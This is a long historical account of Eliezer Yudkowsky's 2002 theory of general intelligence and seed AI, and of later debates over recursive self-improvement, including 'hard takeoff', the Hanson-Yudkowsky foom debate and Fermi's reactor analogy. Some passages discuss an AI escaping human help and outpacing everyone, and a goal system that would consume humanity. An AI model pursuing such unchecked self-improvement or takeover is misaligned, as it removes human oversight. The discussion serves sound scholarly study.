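| It sees a small red ball | It notices that something is wrong and traces the problem to the belief |
| It doubts the belief | It also doubts any conclusion about a red ball's size |

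A classical program usually applies a rule whenever its condition is met. Yudkowsky saw this as one kind of sequitur among many, and a bad one if nothing restrains it, because most of the conclusions would be useless. He also warned programmers not to confuse a belief about a process with the process. Someone with a completely wrong theory of vision can still see, and an AI cannot reason merely because it stores a correct description of reasoning.

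An AI also has to know what its beliefs rely on. Suppose it is 50 per cent confident that an object is blue and 50 per cent confident that blue objects are large. Multiplying gives 25 per cent confidence that the object is large. But if both beliefs follow from a single assumption that the AI holds with 50 per cent confidence, the conclusion follows from it too and deserves 50 per cent. Yudkowsky therefore described confidence as a perception of the whole network of support. He thought it could be useful for a mind to distinguish a conclusion that rests on four independent assumptions, each 80 per cent certain, from one that rests on a single assumption at 40 per cent, although the overall confidence is almost the same (0.8⁴ is about 0.41).

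Mathematics already existed for this part of the theory. Yudkowsky cited the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causal networks, which can be used to calculate how several beliefs depend on a shared source of doubt. The Law of Pragmatism had held that anything so exact was too simple to matter. Yudkowsky now suggested that an AI might begin with both a humanlike and an arithmetical kind of confidence.

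### How the mind keeps to a problem

Sequiturs alone would produce a stream of loosely connected thoughts. Yudkowsky relied partly on attention to connect them. The thought "X is a Y" moves attention to that fact, so sequiturs work on it next and are likely to produce the question "Why is X a Y?" This question stays in the mental image and affects which thoughts follow. Sequiturs search for beliefs that could answer it, and a thought that arises for another reason gets more attention if it helps answer the question.

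Yudkowsky called a question a "thought magnet" and a goal an "action magnet". For example, asking what a ball will do makes the AI think about the ball, while wanting the ball to stop behind another one makes the AI push it. He thought questions could spread through the mind more freely than goals, because a stray thought is less dangerous than a stray action. If a question is important and hard enough, the AI can make finding the answer a goal and reason about how to achieve it, for example by planning an experiment.

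The mind also has to be able to drop a problem. Yudkowsky's example is the sentence "This sentence is false". His AI would at first go round in circles, concluding that the sentence must be false if it is true, and true if it is false. But it could observe its own thoughts much as it observes billiard balls, and would notice that the same two kinds of thought keep recurring. This observation would interrupt the reasoning and become the new subject of thought. The AI could then prove that each kind of thought leads to the other, so the loop can never end.

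Yudkowsky used this case to explain why he did not want programmers to write reasoning as a fixed procedure. A procedure can carry out only the steps its author foresaw, but here an unprompted thought takes over at the right moment. A programmer could add a simple check for repeated steps, but that would stop the loop without helping the AI understand why it occurs. He admitted that nobody would know whether his approach worked until someone tried it.

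### Goals and plans

Yudkowsky left the choice of an AI's ultimate goals to *Creating Friendly AI* and explained how such goals lead to actions. People are a poor model for this because evolution gave them separate drives that once helped them to reproduce. They still want sex, for example, when they use contraception. He wanted an AI to desire most things only because it predicts they lead to something valuable in itself.

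He used the standard definition from decision theory for this, although he usually distrusted such formulas. The total value of an event is its own value plus the sum of its consequences' values, each multiplied by its probability. An action unpleasant enough to count as −2, with a 60 per cent chance of producing something worth 10, has a total value of −2 + 0.6 × 10 = 4.

Subgoals save the AI from repeating the whole calculation. If reaching the station usually gets a traveller to work, they can concentrate on that. But a subgoal is desirable only as far as it can be expected to lead to the goal, and reaching the station after the last train has left is no use. The AI therefore has to describe its subgoals carefully and look out for side effects. Yudkowsky also wanted it to learn general rules that apply to many plans, such as leaving a margin for error.

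Planning uses the same beliefs as prediction, but a planner often works backwards from the result. It also has to compare the results of different actions, since running for a train has no value if the traveller will catch it anyway. And it needs to know causes, while a predictor can use any reliable sign. A falling barometer helps predict a storm, but moving the needle won't cause one.

A plan with several steps also requires an AI to predict its own actions. The first of three steps is worthless unless the AI will carry out the other two. Older planning programs assumed that they would complete the remaining steps. Yudkowsky thought that an AI capable of reasoning about this could properly use the word "I", because it would treat its own future actions as things to decide and another AI's as things to predict. He did not claim that this would make it conscious.

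### Designing a bicycle

In the 2002 theory, deliberation fills gaps in knowledge. Explanation fills gaps about the past, prediction fills gaps about the future, and design fills in the missing parts of an idea for a tool. Curiosity is the search for knowledge without a particular gap to fill, on the reasonable assumption that some of it will be useful.

Yudkowsky's example of design is a bicycle. The designer wants good transport but can't choose that quality directly, just as writers can press any key they like but can't just choose to write as well as Shakespeare. The designer has to work from the general quality down to parts they can choose. Yudkowsky's chain runs from good transport to fast propulsion, then to pushing on the ground, to a wheel, and finally to spokes and tyres.

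The main sequitur in such a chain searches for a belief whose conclusion matches the goal, then suggests that belief's condition as a subgoal. Classical planning treated this step as the core of thought, but Yudkowsky thought it depended on all the levels below it. The table applies his account of the levels to the bicycle, with illustrative details.

| Level | What it contributes to the design |
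|---|---|
| Code | Runs the modalities and the sequiturs |
| Sensory modalities | Provide the experiences of pushing and rolling from which the AI learned, and a space in which it can picture a wheel turning |
| Concepts | Let the AI describe its goal as "fast propulsion" and find beliefs about propulsion without searching through raw images |
| Thoughts | Bring up the belief that a turning wheel pushes against the ground, and add a wheel to the image |
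| Deliberation | Makes the wheel a subgoal, checks it for side effects such as weight, and continues until the AI can make every part |

This is much more than the rewrite had offered on the highest levels, but the chain of reasoning is easy to follow because readers already know what a bicycle looks like. An AI that has reached "pushing on the ground" might think of legs or a pole. The inventive step is choosing the wheel, and the theory leaves that choice to the verifiers.

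### Grades of difficulty

Yudkowsky measured intelligence at this level by what a mind can do with its model of the world. He graded the four bindings, which range from matching the world to finding actions that produce a wanted result, and he also graded the things the mind has to predict or choose.

| Kind of variable | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete | One of a small number of possibilities | Which of 20 actions to take |
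| Quantitative | A number from a very large range | How hard to push a ball |
| Patterned | A combination of several discrete or quantitative elements | A string of letters, or a black-and-white picture |

The two scales are independent, so an AI may be able to predict a pattern but only choose between a few fixed actions. An AI can test each discrete action in its model, but Yudkowsky held that it has to choose quantitative actions by working backwards from the desired result. Even a discrete action becomes quantitative if the AI must choose exactly when to do it. For patterned actions, the AI may have to analyse how actions and results are related, or make small changes and learn which ones help.

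His rule for quantitative actions is too strict. If a lamp gets brighter the further someone turns a dial with a million settings, a program can test ten settings across the whole range, then ten between the two that come closest to the target brightness, and so on. After six rounds, or 60 tests, it finds the right setting without reasoning backwards. The grades still rank tasks sensibly, but passing a harder task does not always require a more intelligent method.

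The scales also do not measure how many subjects a mind can deal with. Citing the AI researcher Peter Voss, Yudkowsky compared abilities to a landscape with hills and spikes. A spike in most places helps with one subject, but a spike in learning raises the rest of the landscape too. He expected projects that built a separate program for each subject to fail even in most of the subjects they chose. He made an exception for senses such as vision, where he thought specialised AI was making real progress.

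### Could anyone build it, or prove it wrong?

A programmer could not have built this mind from the paper, because Yudkowsky had not found a form for concepts that could both recognise things and change images. The programmer would also have had to invent the set of sequiturs, a way of scoring their suggestions, and a way to track objects that no sense represents. But Copycat already looked for correspondences, Eurisko ranked its ideas by interest, and planning programs had worked backwards from goals for decades. With these precedents and some hand-written concepts, a small team could probably have made a simple version for the billiards world. The team could then have compared suggestion and selection with a fixed procedure on the same puzzles, to test Yudkowsky's main reason for rejecting fixed procedures.

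Yudkowsky described two "tests of fire" for a theory like his. One was to show that it explained the evidence from psychology and neuroscience better than its rivals and made useful new predictions. The other was to build a mind. He planned to do the second as soon as the Institute found the money, and accepted that this might leave less time to fix the gaps in the paper. He did not promise success, but he claimed to have avoided the known causes of AI's past failures, so that if his theory failed, it would be for a new reason.

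Building a mind is a demanding test of a theory, but failure is weak evidence that the theory is wrong, because it might be due to bad programming, a missing part or too little computing power. Some of Yudkowsky's narrower claims were easier to check. Psychologists can test his guess about language, which predicts that animals that cannot learn words also cannot keep a category in mind and apply it to something they meet later. Anyone who built enough good specialised programs could refute his claim about them.

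The claim about mental images is the most important of these and the hardest to state precisely, because Yudkowsky used "perceptual" so broadly. Some people report that they never see pictures in their minds, yet they reason well. He could have answered that their images are unconscious or abstract.

In July 2006 Yudkowsky wrote that many of his opinions had changed, but that the paper was still "a decent hypothesis" about the evolutionary psychology of human intelligence. Such a hypothesis needs to be tested against evidence from psychology and neuroscience, something he had passed over in 2002.

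## Self-improvement in the 2002 theory compared with 1998

Yudkowsky listed seed AI near the top of the 1998 draft's contents, ahead of every part of the mind. In the 2002 paper he put it last, in Part III, where he discussed what could happen once someone had built the mind described in Part II. He now warned that building a seed AI would not avoid the problem of general intelligence, because self-improvement helps only once an AI has some intelligence to apply to itself.

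Yudkowsky made the same point in February 2002, when he estimated general intelligence at 80 per cent of the effort and self-improvement and Friendliness at 10 per cent each. He was replying to Simon McClenahan, who had suggested on the Extropians list that Friendliness and self-improvement were separate applications that programmers would write on top of a general AI.

He gave no basis for these figures, but they quantify a point he had conceded to Gingell in 1999, that whoever wrote a program able to understand its own code would already have solved the interesting part. The 10 per cent for Friendliness looks low, given that his document on the subject was more than twice as long as his paper on general intelligence, though writing about Friendliness is different work from building it.

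### What evolution could not do

Yudkowsky expected designed minds to have advantages over evolved ones because programmers routinely make changes that help only when made together, which evolution cannot do. His example in Part III was the genetic code. DNA has 64 three-letter units, called codons, but uses them to specify only 20 amino acids and a stop signal, so many codons are duplicates. Reassigning a duplicate to a new amino acid could allow new kinds of protein, but every gene that already used that codon would go wrong unless millions of other changes happened at the same moment.

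The higher levels of the human mind grew out of the lower ones and suit them fairly well, but the lower levels formed before deliberation existed. People can think about their thoughts, but they therefore cannot inspect or adjust the machinery that forms their concepts. A designer who plans for deliberation can build the lower levels to support it.

### Ten advantages of a designed mind

Yudkowsky attributed these advantages to "minds-in-general" because AI's past failures made any prediction about AI sound audacious.

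| Possible advantage | Reason |
|---|---|
| New senses | People have no sense for program code, but programmers could give an AI one |
| Mixing deliberate and automatic thought | Computers can move processing power between tasks, so a mind could speed up simple reasoning, or think carefully about jobs that are automatic in people |
| Access to its own workings | People cannot observe how they store memories or direct attention |
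| More hardware | A brain has a fixed maximum size and loses neurons with age |
| Merging | AIs could share memories and skills directly, without putting them into words |
| Different strengths in the hardware | Computers are good at exact copying, precise arithmetic and recording their own steps |
| Speed | Neurons manage about 200 steps a second in a row, and chips manage billions |
| No outdated drives | Evolution fitted human appetites and boredom to the lives of distant ancestors |
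| Designs that evolution missed | Programmers can plan ahead and change several parts at once |
| Self-improvement | A more intelligent AI can find further ways to improve itself |

He also listed human advantages. The brain had far more raw power than any supercomputer of 2002, its neurons are naturally good at completing patterns, and its design has a long record of working. He warned that the strengths of ordinary programs, such as never getting bored, might not carry over to a real AI, just as the traits of amoebas are a poor guide to humans. This warning applies to some of the AI advantages he listed. If an AI's concepts are loose and tolerant of errors, as he wanted, its thoughts will not automatically be as precise as the chips it runs on.

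In the entry on merging, Yudkowsky answered More's 1998 argument that many people dividing up a problem could match one fast thinker. He wrote that people work in groups because they cannot combine their brains into a bigger one, and that six humans have a fair advantage over one, but one human has a tremendous advantage over six chimpanzees. The comparison shows that one better brain can outperform several lesser ones, but not that a merged mind would have the same kind of advantage, since the human brain may differ from the chimpanzee's in organisation as well as size.

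Yudkowsky compared the growth of computing power with human evolution. The prefrontal cortex, which handles planning, grew about sixfold relative to what is normal for a primate in the five million years between *Australopithecus* and modern humans. Computing power that doubles every 18 months grows sixfold in 3.9 years. An AI project with an impressive result might also raise the money for a machine hundreds of times larger. Yudkowsky granted that intelligence depends more on software than on hardware. In 1998 he had made computing power one of three quantities that determine an AI's course, but in 2002 it was one item in a list, with no equation.

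### Weak and strong self-improvement

In September 1998 Hanson compared a seed AI with human progress. Yudkowsky replied that evolution improving humans was A optimised by B, while a seed AI, which improves itself, was C optimised by C. In 2002 he developed this into a distinction between two kinds of process.

In a weakly self-improving process, a mechanism that stays the same works on a growing store of material. Yudkowsky's main example is human knowledge. Each discovery makes others easier, so knowledge grows exponentially, but the brains that produce it have hardly changed. Human evolution was also weakly self-improving, because new adaptations opened the way to others while natural selection worked as before. In a strongly self-improving process, the improvements make the improver more intelligent. He knew of no example in nature.

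Yudkowsky made nearly the same distinction in 1998 and 2002 but drew different conclusions from it. In October 1998 he argued that growth had to be either flat or sharp. He described growth with the equation y′ = f(y), where y is the AI's level and y′ is how fast that level rises, and held that any reasonable function f gives one of these two results.

Self-improvement does not have to either stall or snap upwards. Suppose the level of intelligence starts at 1 and always rises at a rate equal to its own square root, so that more intelligence helps, but by less each time. The level grows steadily, reaching 4 after two units of time, 9 after four and 36 after ten. If the rate equals the level itself, the level after ten units is about 22,000. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether a function like the square root is reasonable.

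By 2002 Yudkowsky had given up predicting the shape of the self-improvement curve. A seed AI starts with very little intelligence, so its growth might be slower than exponential early on and faster later. He concluded that human progress could not show what the curve would look like. This is fair, but if nothing in nature resembles a strongly self-improving process, then nature provides no evidence that such a process would be either fast or slow.

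### Why the levels matter

Yudkowsky called the start of this process "self-encapsulation". Suppose an AI rewrites the routine that searches its memory, so that it now partly wrote that routine itself. If the programmers later make the AI more intelligent in some other way, it can improve the routine again, so their one improvement produces a second. These secondary gains are small while the AI has rewritten only a few small parts, and Yudkowsky expected the programmers to do nearly all the useful work in the early years.

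The levels explain how a mind can improve itself without circularity. In the paper, low-level systems such as memory give rise to talents, and talents plus experience give rise to skill in particular subjects, including programming. People already use what they know to gain more expertise. A seed AI could also use its skills to improve its talents and then the low-level systems beneath them, though each step down would require more intelligence than the one before.

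Yudkowsky had long answered the charge of circularity by saying that the AI works on one module at a time. In 2002 he added in a note that the low-level systems differ in kind from the intelligence built on them, so an AI that speeds up its memory search is not trying to improve "intelligence" directly. This is a better answer because it explains why the small tasks are easier than the large one. But it gives the AI no way to judge a change to its thinking as a whole. Yudkowsky expected programmers to supply clear performance measures for small parts at first, and proposed nothing similar for large ones.

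The AI would eventually need its own theory of levels. At the most advanced stage of self-understanding in the paper, it can trace how its idea of what intelligence is connects to the thinking it observes in itself, and how that thinking connects to its source code. Only then could it invent a new mental process and fit it into the rest of its mind. An AI that understood its code only as code could make the code faster but would not know what it was for. Finney had this complaint about the codic cortex.

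### AIs below the human level

Yudkowsky described several separate scales of progress, because an AI might be far along on one and not on another.

| Stage | Understanding of its code | Finding improvements | Share of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rewrites code without changing the method | Applies fixed routines until they run out | No more use than an ordinary compiler |
| 2 | Replaces one method with another that serves the same simple purpose | Searches, with exponentially more computing for each extra gain | Improves a few parts, mainly as a sign of progress |
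| 3 | Connects simple measures of usefulness to particular methods, and so can invent new ones | Always sees many small improvements, but only programmers open up new kinds | Does much of the work, while the programmers supply the creativity |
| 4 | Connects its idea of intelligence to its source code | Sometimes opens up new kinds of improvement by itself | Makes the same kinds of improvement as the programmers, who are still better or have more time |

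In 2002 Yudkowsky thought even the second stage of understanding was out of reach if the AI had to work out by itself what purpose two methods shared. Scientific American now reports that leading AI models write and refine their own software, and asks whether each improvement could lead to further, larger ones.

Another scale measures overall intelligence. A tool-level AI does what its programmers specified, or learns within one subject by a method they chose. A prehuman AI has some mind-like behaviour but little that resembles human intelligence. A general kitchen robot might be a prehuman chef, but a toaster oven is not. An infrahuman AI has the same basic character as a human mind but is much weaker, and Yudkowsky's test was whether people who talk to it recognise that they are talking to a mind.

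The scales do not have to advance together. Compilers were already better than people at most low-level code optimization, because they are fast and do not get bored. Yudkowsky thought that an AI with a sense for code might likewise beat its makers at programming while still infrahuman overall. The sense could cover a simple teaching language, the AI's internal procedures, the language its programmers used and the underlying machine code.

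### What became of the Transcend Point

The scales stop just before the AI equals its programmers. Yudkowsky explained that AI researchers treated anything beyond this as taboo, but he went on to discuss it. He described a point of open-ended self-improvement, after which progress continues without human help. The AI makes all the improvements it can see, and the gain is enough for it to see the next set. This is the Transcend Point of 1998 in plainer words. He also kept the image of falling dominoes from a heading in the 1998 draft.

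By August 2001 Yudkowsky had become much less sure when an AI's self-improvement would take off. In September 1998 he had expected the feedback to start when an AI gained the ability that people use to design programs. He had guessed that this architectural bottleneck would be the last one. By 2001 he was using the term "hard takeoff" for a rise in intelligence that needs no significant human help and does not stop until the AI is well past human intelligence. He thought it would probably begin when an AI's intelligence was humanlike but still well short of a person's. He admitted that he knew of several abilities that should be sufficient for a takeoff, but not which of them were necessary.

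In the paper he wrote that nobody had any idea where the point was or how fast progress would be after it. Reaching it might not even require general intelligence, since evolution had produced human minds without having any. He found this disturbing because he could not think of a way to give an unthinking system human moral concerns. The single bottleneck had become a matter of degree. In the third stage only programmers can open up new kinds of improvement, and in the fourth the AI sometimes can.

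By 2002 Yudkowsky had grown more confident that an AI would not stay at the human level for long. In 1998 he had allowed that it might stay there for up to ten years. In 2002 he called human-equivalent AI a "chimera" and thought that AIs could remain for a long time below or above the human level, but not at it.

His main reason was that humans are the first species intelligent enough to build a culture and ask such questions. They appeared as soon as evolution produced enough intelligence to do so, which makes the human level a minimum for asking and is no evidence of a maximum. It would be a great coincidence if that minimum were also the limit for all minds.

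This is a strong argument against a natural ceiling at the human level, but a weaker one against a long stall near it. Such a stall would not have to be a coincidence, because the programmers are human and an AI built from their ideas may run out of improvements at about the point where they do. Yudkowsky had described this possibility in 1998. His ten advantages partly answer the objection, since extra hardware or a sense for code could take an AI past its programmers, but the conclusion then depends on those advantages.

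### Goertzel's three depths

On the SL4 list that February, Goertzel compared three kinds of self-modification. The human brain keeps its basic learning rules and changes its higher-level methods of learning and representing knowledge. A more flexible brain could add new chemical signals or alter how its neurons conduct. The most flexible could rebuild itself molecule by molecule and replace its neurons with something else. He called these categories crude but thought mathematics could make them exact, perhaps the following month.

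On 27 February Yudkowsky answered that the human brain was a weakly self-improving process and the other two were strongly self-improving. To him, weak self-improvement seemed to change a mind's contents and strong self-improvement its source code. This does not match his own scheme of levels, in which neurons take the place of code, so a brain that changes how its neurons conduct is editing its code.

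The human case also fits badly, because someone who learns statistics or note-taking becomes better at learning, while Yudkowsky's weak process requires an improver that stays the same. Goertzel had included this kind of improvement in his description. Yudkowsky could count the new methods as knowledge and only the brain as the improver. The boundary between weak and strong then depends on what counts as the improver, and Hanson would have counted a whole society.

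Goertzel planned for his own system, Novamente, to rewrite at first only the procedures that controlled its thinking and leave its main source code alone. These procedures were in a special high-level language and would run about a hundred times slower than ordinary code, which he hoped to cut to ten times. Leitl objected that a system trying to improve itself needs more computing power, so its makers could not accept the slowdown. Samantha Atkins defended Goertzel, arguing that people and AIs both need clear tools to think with and that some of the lost speed could be regained later.

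### Szegedy's objection

Christian Szegedy, writing from the University of Bonn, replied to Goertzel less than half an hour after Yudkowsky did. He thought Goertzel had confused what a system is made of with its abstract structure. Almost any reasonably complex system is a universal computer, able to carry out any computation that another can if it has enough time and memory, so two such systems differ only in efficiency. To show that one kind of self-modification is better, someone would have to describe particular tasks, choose a measure of efficiency and demonstrate a difference. Szegedy thought it almost impossible to prove how fast a system could do most tasks, and doubted that anyone had such a result.

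Goertzel's essay *Intelligence, Mind and Self-Modification* (March 2002) distinguished changes in a system's state that make it more intelligent from changes in the way it operates. He tried to add a third kind, changes to its basic components, such as a chip in the brain that does instant arithmetic. He could not see how this differed in quality from learning a new skill, and concluded that it differed mainly in extent. He could still rank changes by depth, from hardware up through the programming language to the easily altered parts of the AI. But he admitted that a mathematical version of this ranking involved arbitrary decisions and that nobody had yet proved anything with one.

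Part of Szegedy's objection applies to Yudkowsky's paper, which appeared in April, although he was not criticising it. The objection does not damage the claim that a seed AI could do better than a brain, because most of the ten advantages are about efficiency. His demand for proof is also stricter than an engineer needs. A team could build two versions of a program, let only one rewrite its learning rules, and see which did better on the same tasks after a month.

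The objection does apply to Yudkowsky's claims about growth. He wrote about exponential curves and improvements large enough to reveal the next ones, but gave no unit for measuring either. Without a unit, nobody can tell whether an AI's latest gain is larger than the one before, which determines whether each improvement keeps leading to another. In 2013 Yudkowsky noted that nobody had still formally modelled more intelligent agents producing even more intelligent ones.

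The lower stages on his scales are much easier to test. A tester can give a program two ways of storing the same list and check whether it discovers, without help, that they serve the same purpose. Testers can also count how many improvements came from the AI and how many from its programmers. The top stage requires a "genuine" gain in smartness or creativity, but the paper gives no test for that.

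## What became of the theory after 2002

Yudkowsky began to move away from the theory within months of releasing the draft. In 2008 he described the change in a series of essays on the blog Overcoming Bias, warning that he was unsure of the order of events and even the years. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* he put the turning point in late 2002. A reader who remembered the period thought the change had mostly happened a year earlier. The later date fits Yudkowsky's account better, because he remembered having the decisive idea after he wrote the paper.

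### From levels to optimization

Gilliam had asked whether the design stayed too close to the human mind, and Yudkowsky had answered that engineers could not build a completely alien one. According to *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he gave up this position because of a science fiction story he never finished, which involved a physical effect that reaches back in time. If the effect guarantees that event C happens, it also guarantees an earlier event B that leads to C, and a still earlier event A that leads to B. The effect reliably produces a particular result without thinking or evolving.

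Until then, Yudkowsky had compared only natural selection and intelligence as sources of things as intricate as an eye or a watch, and had treated them as opposites because only intelligence looks ahead. The imaginary effect was a third source, so he looked for what all three had in common. He settled on the idea of an optimization process, which narrows the future to a small set of possible outcomes. For example, a heap of metal parts can be arranged in billions of ways, but only a few are working clocks. A clockmaker makes it nearly certain that the parts end up in one of those few arrangements.

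This definition does not mention levels, concepts or mental images, so it gave Yudkowsky the answer to Gilliam that he had lacked in 2002. The way the human mind is organized could now be one of many ways to produce intelligence.

It also changed how Yudkowsky thought about goals. If intelligence means achieving goals, people can still wonder whether an AI would judge some goals to be better than others, or would realise that its programmers had meant something else. These questions make no sense for a device that steers towards an outcome. Yudkowsky now pictured an AI as a model that links possible actions to their results, and a utility function that scores each result. Depending on the function, such a machine could steer the future anywhere. Bostrom had made much the same point in 1998 with his universe of park benches. In 2001 Yudkowsky had not been sure that a superintelligence could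 turn everything within its reach into paperclips.

Yudkowsky later concluded that the goal system he had designed in 1997 would have wiped out the human species for nothing. As far as the design made sense at all, it would have turned everything into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run. The interim goal system of the 1998 draft seems open to the same objection, because it gave the AI a reason to gather means before it had identified any goal to use them for.

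Some of Yudkowsky's readers objected to the new idea. One of them, Roko, denied that every mind maximises a utility function. Roko argued that in a universe with only two states, A and B, a program that switches between them forever does not maximise any score that depends only on the current state. Another commenter, Shane, replied that it does maximise a score that rewards switching. Roko answered that if scores can depend on the whole history of the universe, every possible agent trivially maximises one. Yudkowsky agreed that not all minds are good optimisers and described humans as "hacks". Roko's point is a stronger objection to the utility function than to the idea of squeezing the future, since one can still ask how narrow a range of futures a process leads to.

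Another reader asked Yudkowsky whether he now thought engineers could create a completely alien mind, and whether he had a feasible design for one. The definition describes what a mind does but not how to build one, whereas the 2002 paper had at least offered a list of parts.

### One of his worst mistakes and one of his best

Yudkowsky also changed his mind about mathematics. In *My Best and Worst Mistake* he explained why he had refused for years even to define intelligence. He had seen AI researchers define it as something like logical reasoning, write a simple program that proved theorems, and announce that they had created intelligence. He had also seen projects with elegant mathematics produce only toy systems. He concluded that no neat equation would work for real intelligence. This belief became the Law of Pragmatism.

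By 2000 he allowed one exception to his rule, Bayes's theorem, which specifies how much new evidence should change a belief. He later remarked that this exception either made his mistake smaller or should have made him suspect the whole rule. It should have, because a theory of thinking needs an account of how evidence changes beliefs, and the theorem is an exact one. He blamed his attitude mainly on having read too few AI books, and the wrong ones. He had dismissed the field as dead, so he did not look hard enough for its sound mathematics.

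He considered the belief one of his best mistakes because it kept him from rushing to program his first bright idea. Expecting no simple answer, he studied psychology, brain anatomy and evolutionary biology. He learned from brain anatomy to expect a mind to have parts like the visual cortex, whereas a common mistake in AI was to give it parts like a module for trading shares.

It was one of his worst mistakes because "informal" can mean "held to low standards". He did not think he should have forced a definition early, since people who know nothing of atoms cannot define fire and do better to call it "that orangey-bright thing" while they investigate. But he now held that nobody should draw firm conclusions at that stage.

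By this standard, the 2002 paper's most confident claims were its weakest. The claim that an AI needs sensory modalities, for example, depended on a very broad use of "perceptual". The paper's survey of vision and concept learning came from studies Yudkowsky did not regret, but he now thought that an AI should look nothing like a human brain.

By the time the chapter came out in print in 2007, Yudkowsky had already moved on from its theory. In 2006 Eric Baum, who had written a book about the nature of thought, told him on the SL4 list that he had enjoyed the paper and agreed that thinking requires depth and complexity. Yudkowsky replied that he now disagreed with how he had used the word "complexity" in 2002.

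### Did anyone build it?

Nobody seems to have built the design or any substantial part of it. Yudkowsky had planned to start building when the Institute found the money, but by the end of 2002 he no longer believed in the plan. His new view of goals gave him another reason to wait, since a working mind might be a disaster if nobody knew exactly what it would aim for.

The theory still had defenders on SL4. In October 2005 Richard Loosemore, a list member with his own approach to general AI, said that it had not solved the grounding problem, the question of how a program's symbols get their meaning. Michael Wilson, who was also working on a general AI, agreed, but thought that the paper proposed a solution in the abstract, "albeit without much constructive detail", and that most proposals of this kind still needed experiments. Wilson's description fits the paper's account of how an AI might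 learn "five", which depends on a step that Yudkowsky never explained.

Loosemore wanted software that would let a researcher without expert programming skills create a hundred designs for a mind in a week. The designs would differ in their small-scale mechanisms, and the researcher would give them all the same data and compare their behavior. Wilson objected that people cannot invent designs that fast, so the hundred would be either very simple or nearly identical. The proposal would still have suited the 2002 theory better than anything the theory's supporters did, because it could have shown whether small changes to a concept's form make learning easier or harder.

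Wilson's preferences show how far opinion had moved from the Law of Pragmatism. He expected a formally verifiable AI to look more like ordinary software than like a living thing, and to run more efficiently on existing computers. He did not have a formal theory of Friendly AI, but he thought the Institute was making steady progress towards one. Loosemore called this work "armchair speculation".

### Self-improvement without the architecture

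The argument about self-improvement outlasted the design because it depended little on the design. Yudkowsky had used the levels to explain why self-improvement is not circular, but a program of any design might be able to rewrite itself. He and Hanson could therefore resume their 1998 dispute ten years later without discussing modalities or concepts.

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated "foom", their word for a very rapid rise in an AI's abilities, in a long exchange of blog posts. Carl Shulman and James Miller also contributed. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts.

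Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. Some tools help improve other tools, and they can do so in a loop, in which A helps improve B, B helps improve C and C helps improve A. If the loop is short and the help is strong, all the tools may improve together quickly. Such bursts usually run out soon, and Hanson counted no more than three in history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. UberTool plans to keep its improvements to itself until it can take over most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

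Hanson then gave the real case of Douglas Engelbart, an American computer scientist who proposed in 1962 using computers to create tools that would rapidly improve one another. In 1968 Engelbart's team gave the first public demonstration of a computer mouse, along with hypertext, email and video conferencing. Few people have foreseen a technology so well, but the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that the team would have survived even if it had seen modern software. In his view, good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones usually come from a big community of builders and users.

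Yudkowsky thought human brains were a better precedent for AI than tools were. Hanson had listed conditions that let one competitor get far ahead of others, and Yudkowsky added "recursivity", how quickly a competitor can use its output or turn it into changes in its own structure. He thought recursivity largely explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Hanson was not sure he understood the term, and did not see why AIs should be better able to build on their successes than teams of people with tools.

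In the 2002 paper's terms, Engelbart's team was only weakly self-improving, because its tools got better while its members' brains stayed the same. The example is therefore poor evidence about a program that can change how it thinks. It does support Hanson's claim that one large insight is rarely enough, which may apply to designs for a mind as much as to computer tools.

Yudkowsky still believed that a small group could build a general intelligence. When he listed his positions near the end of the debate, he wrote that a well-designed mind should need far less data and computing than a person. He therefore thought that a few programmers could supply enough for its early education, and that it could later learn from the large amount of electronic material available. In his 2002 design, programmers were also supposed to teach the AI, using pegs and gates.

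In 2013 Yudkowsky explained the question using the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in December 1942. Physicists use *k* for the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and keeps growing if it is above 1. *k* corresponds to the ratio of each gain to the previous one in the 1998 argument.

Fermi's reactor had a *k* of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. About 0.6 per cent of the neutrons appeared late, when the products of earlier reactions broke down. Without them, *k* was 0.9946, so growth depended on the late neutrons, which made it slow enough to control. If *k* had been 1.0006 from the immediate neutrons alone, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

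The timing of returns matters in the same way for an AI. One that needs new chip factories has to wait for them, while one that can rewrite its software or get more existing computers can use its gains at once. Yudkowsky set out three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Value of *k* | Main argument for it | What would happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fizzle | Below 1 | Equal gains in performance need exponentially more computing | Even an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann is not worth its cost |
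| Combustion | Slightly above 1 | The world economy has grown roughly exponentially, and one AI is small beside it | Growth speeds up gradually as AIs do more of the work |
| Explosion | Well above 1, with quick returns | Evolution did not need exponentially more effort for each gain in human ability, and an AI can reinvest in its own mind as people never could | The first AI to sustain its gains soon leaves everyone behind |

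He attributed the second view roughly to Hanson, who had not confirmed it. The first view is the easiest to express in numbers. Suppose an AI puts 1,000 units of work into improving itself and gains the logarithm of that amount, which is 3. With 1,003 units, it then gains 3.0013, and repeating the step raises this figure by less than a millionth, so the AI stops improving almost immediately.

Fermi had calculated in advance that the reaction would begin to sustain itself between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody understood minds well enough to make such a prediction about an AI, but he hoped to get rougher answers from human evolution, the growth of computing power and the progress of chess programs. In 1998 he had answered Hanson by appealing to his knowledge of his own design. By 2013 he no longer had a design to appeal to, and other people could check his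 argument more easily because the evidence was public.

### The dispute of 2022

In June 2022 Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that people should not give outsized weight to Yudkowsky's judgment about the dangers of AI. He counted the 2002 paper among Yudkowsky's early errors. By 2022 the most successful AI programs came from deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data.

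Gwern Branwen, a writer who had followed Yudkowsky's work since about 2003, replied that deep learning's success did not make the paper wrong. According to Branwen, Yudkowsky had said that neural networks and simulated evolution would be extremely dangerous when they worked and very hard to make safe, but had never said that they could not work. Branwen thought that events had favoured Yudkowsky, because simple, general programs of a few dozen lines were solving problems in many fields using much more computing power. Branwen did not defend everything from the period, and recalled having thought the idea behind Flare ludicrous.

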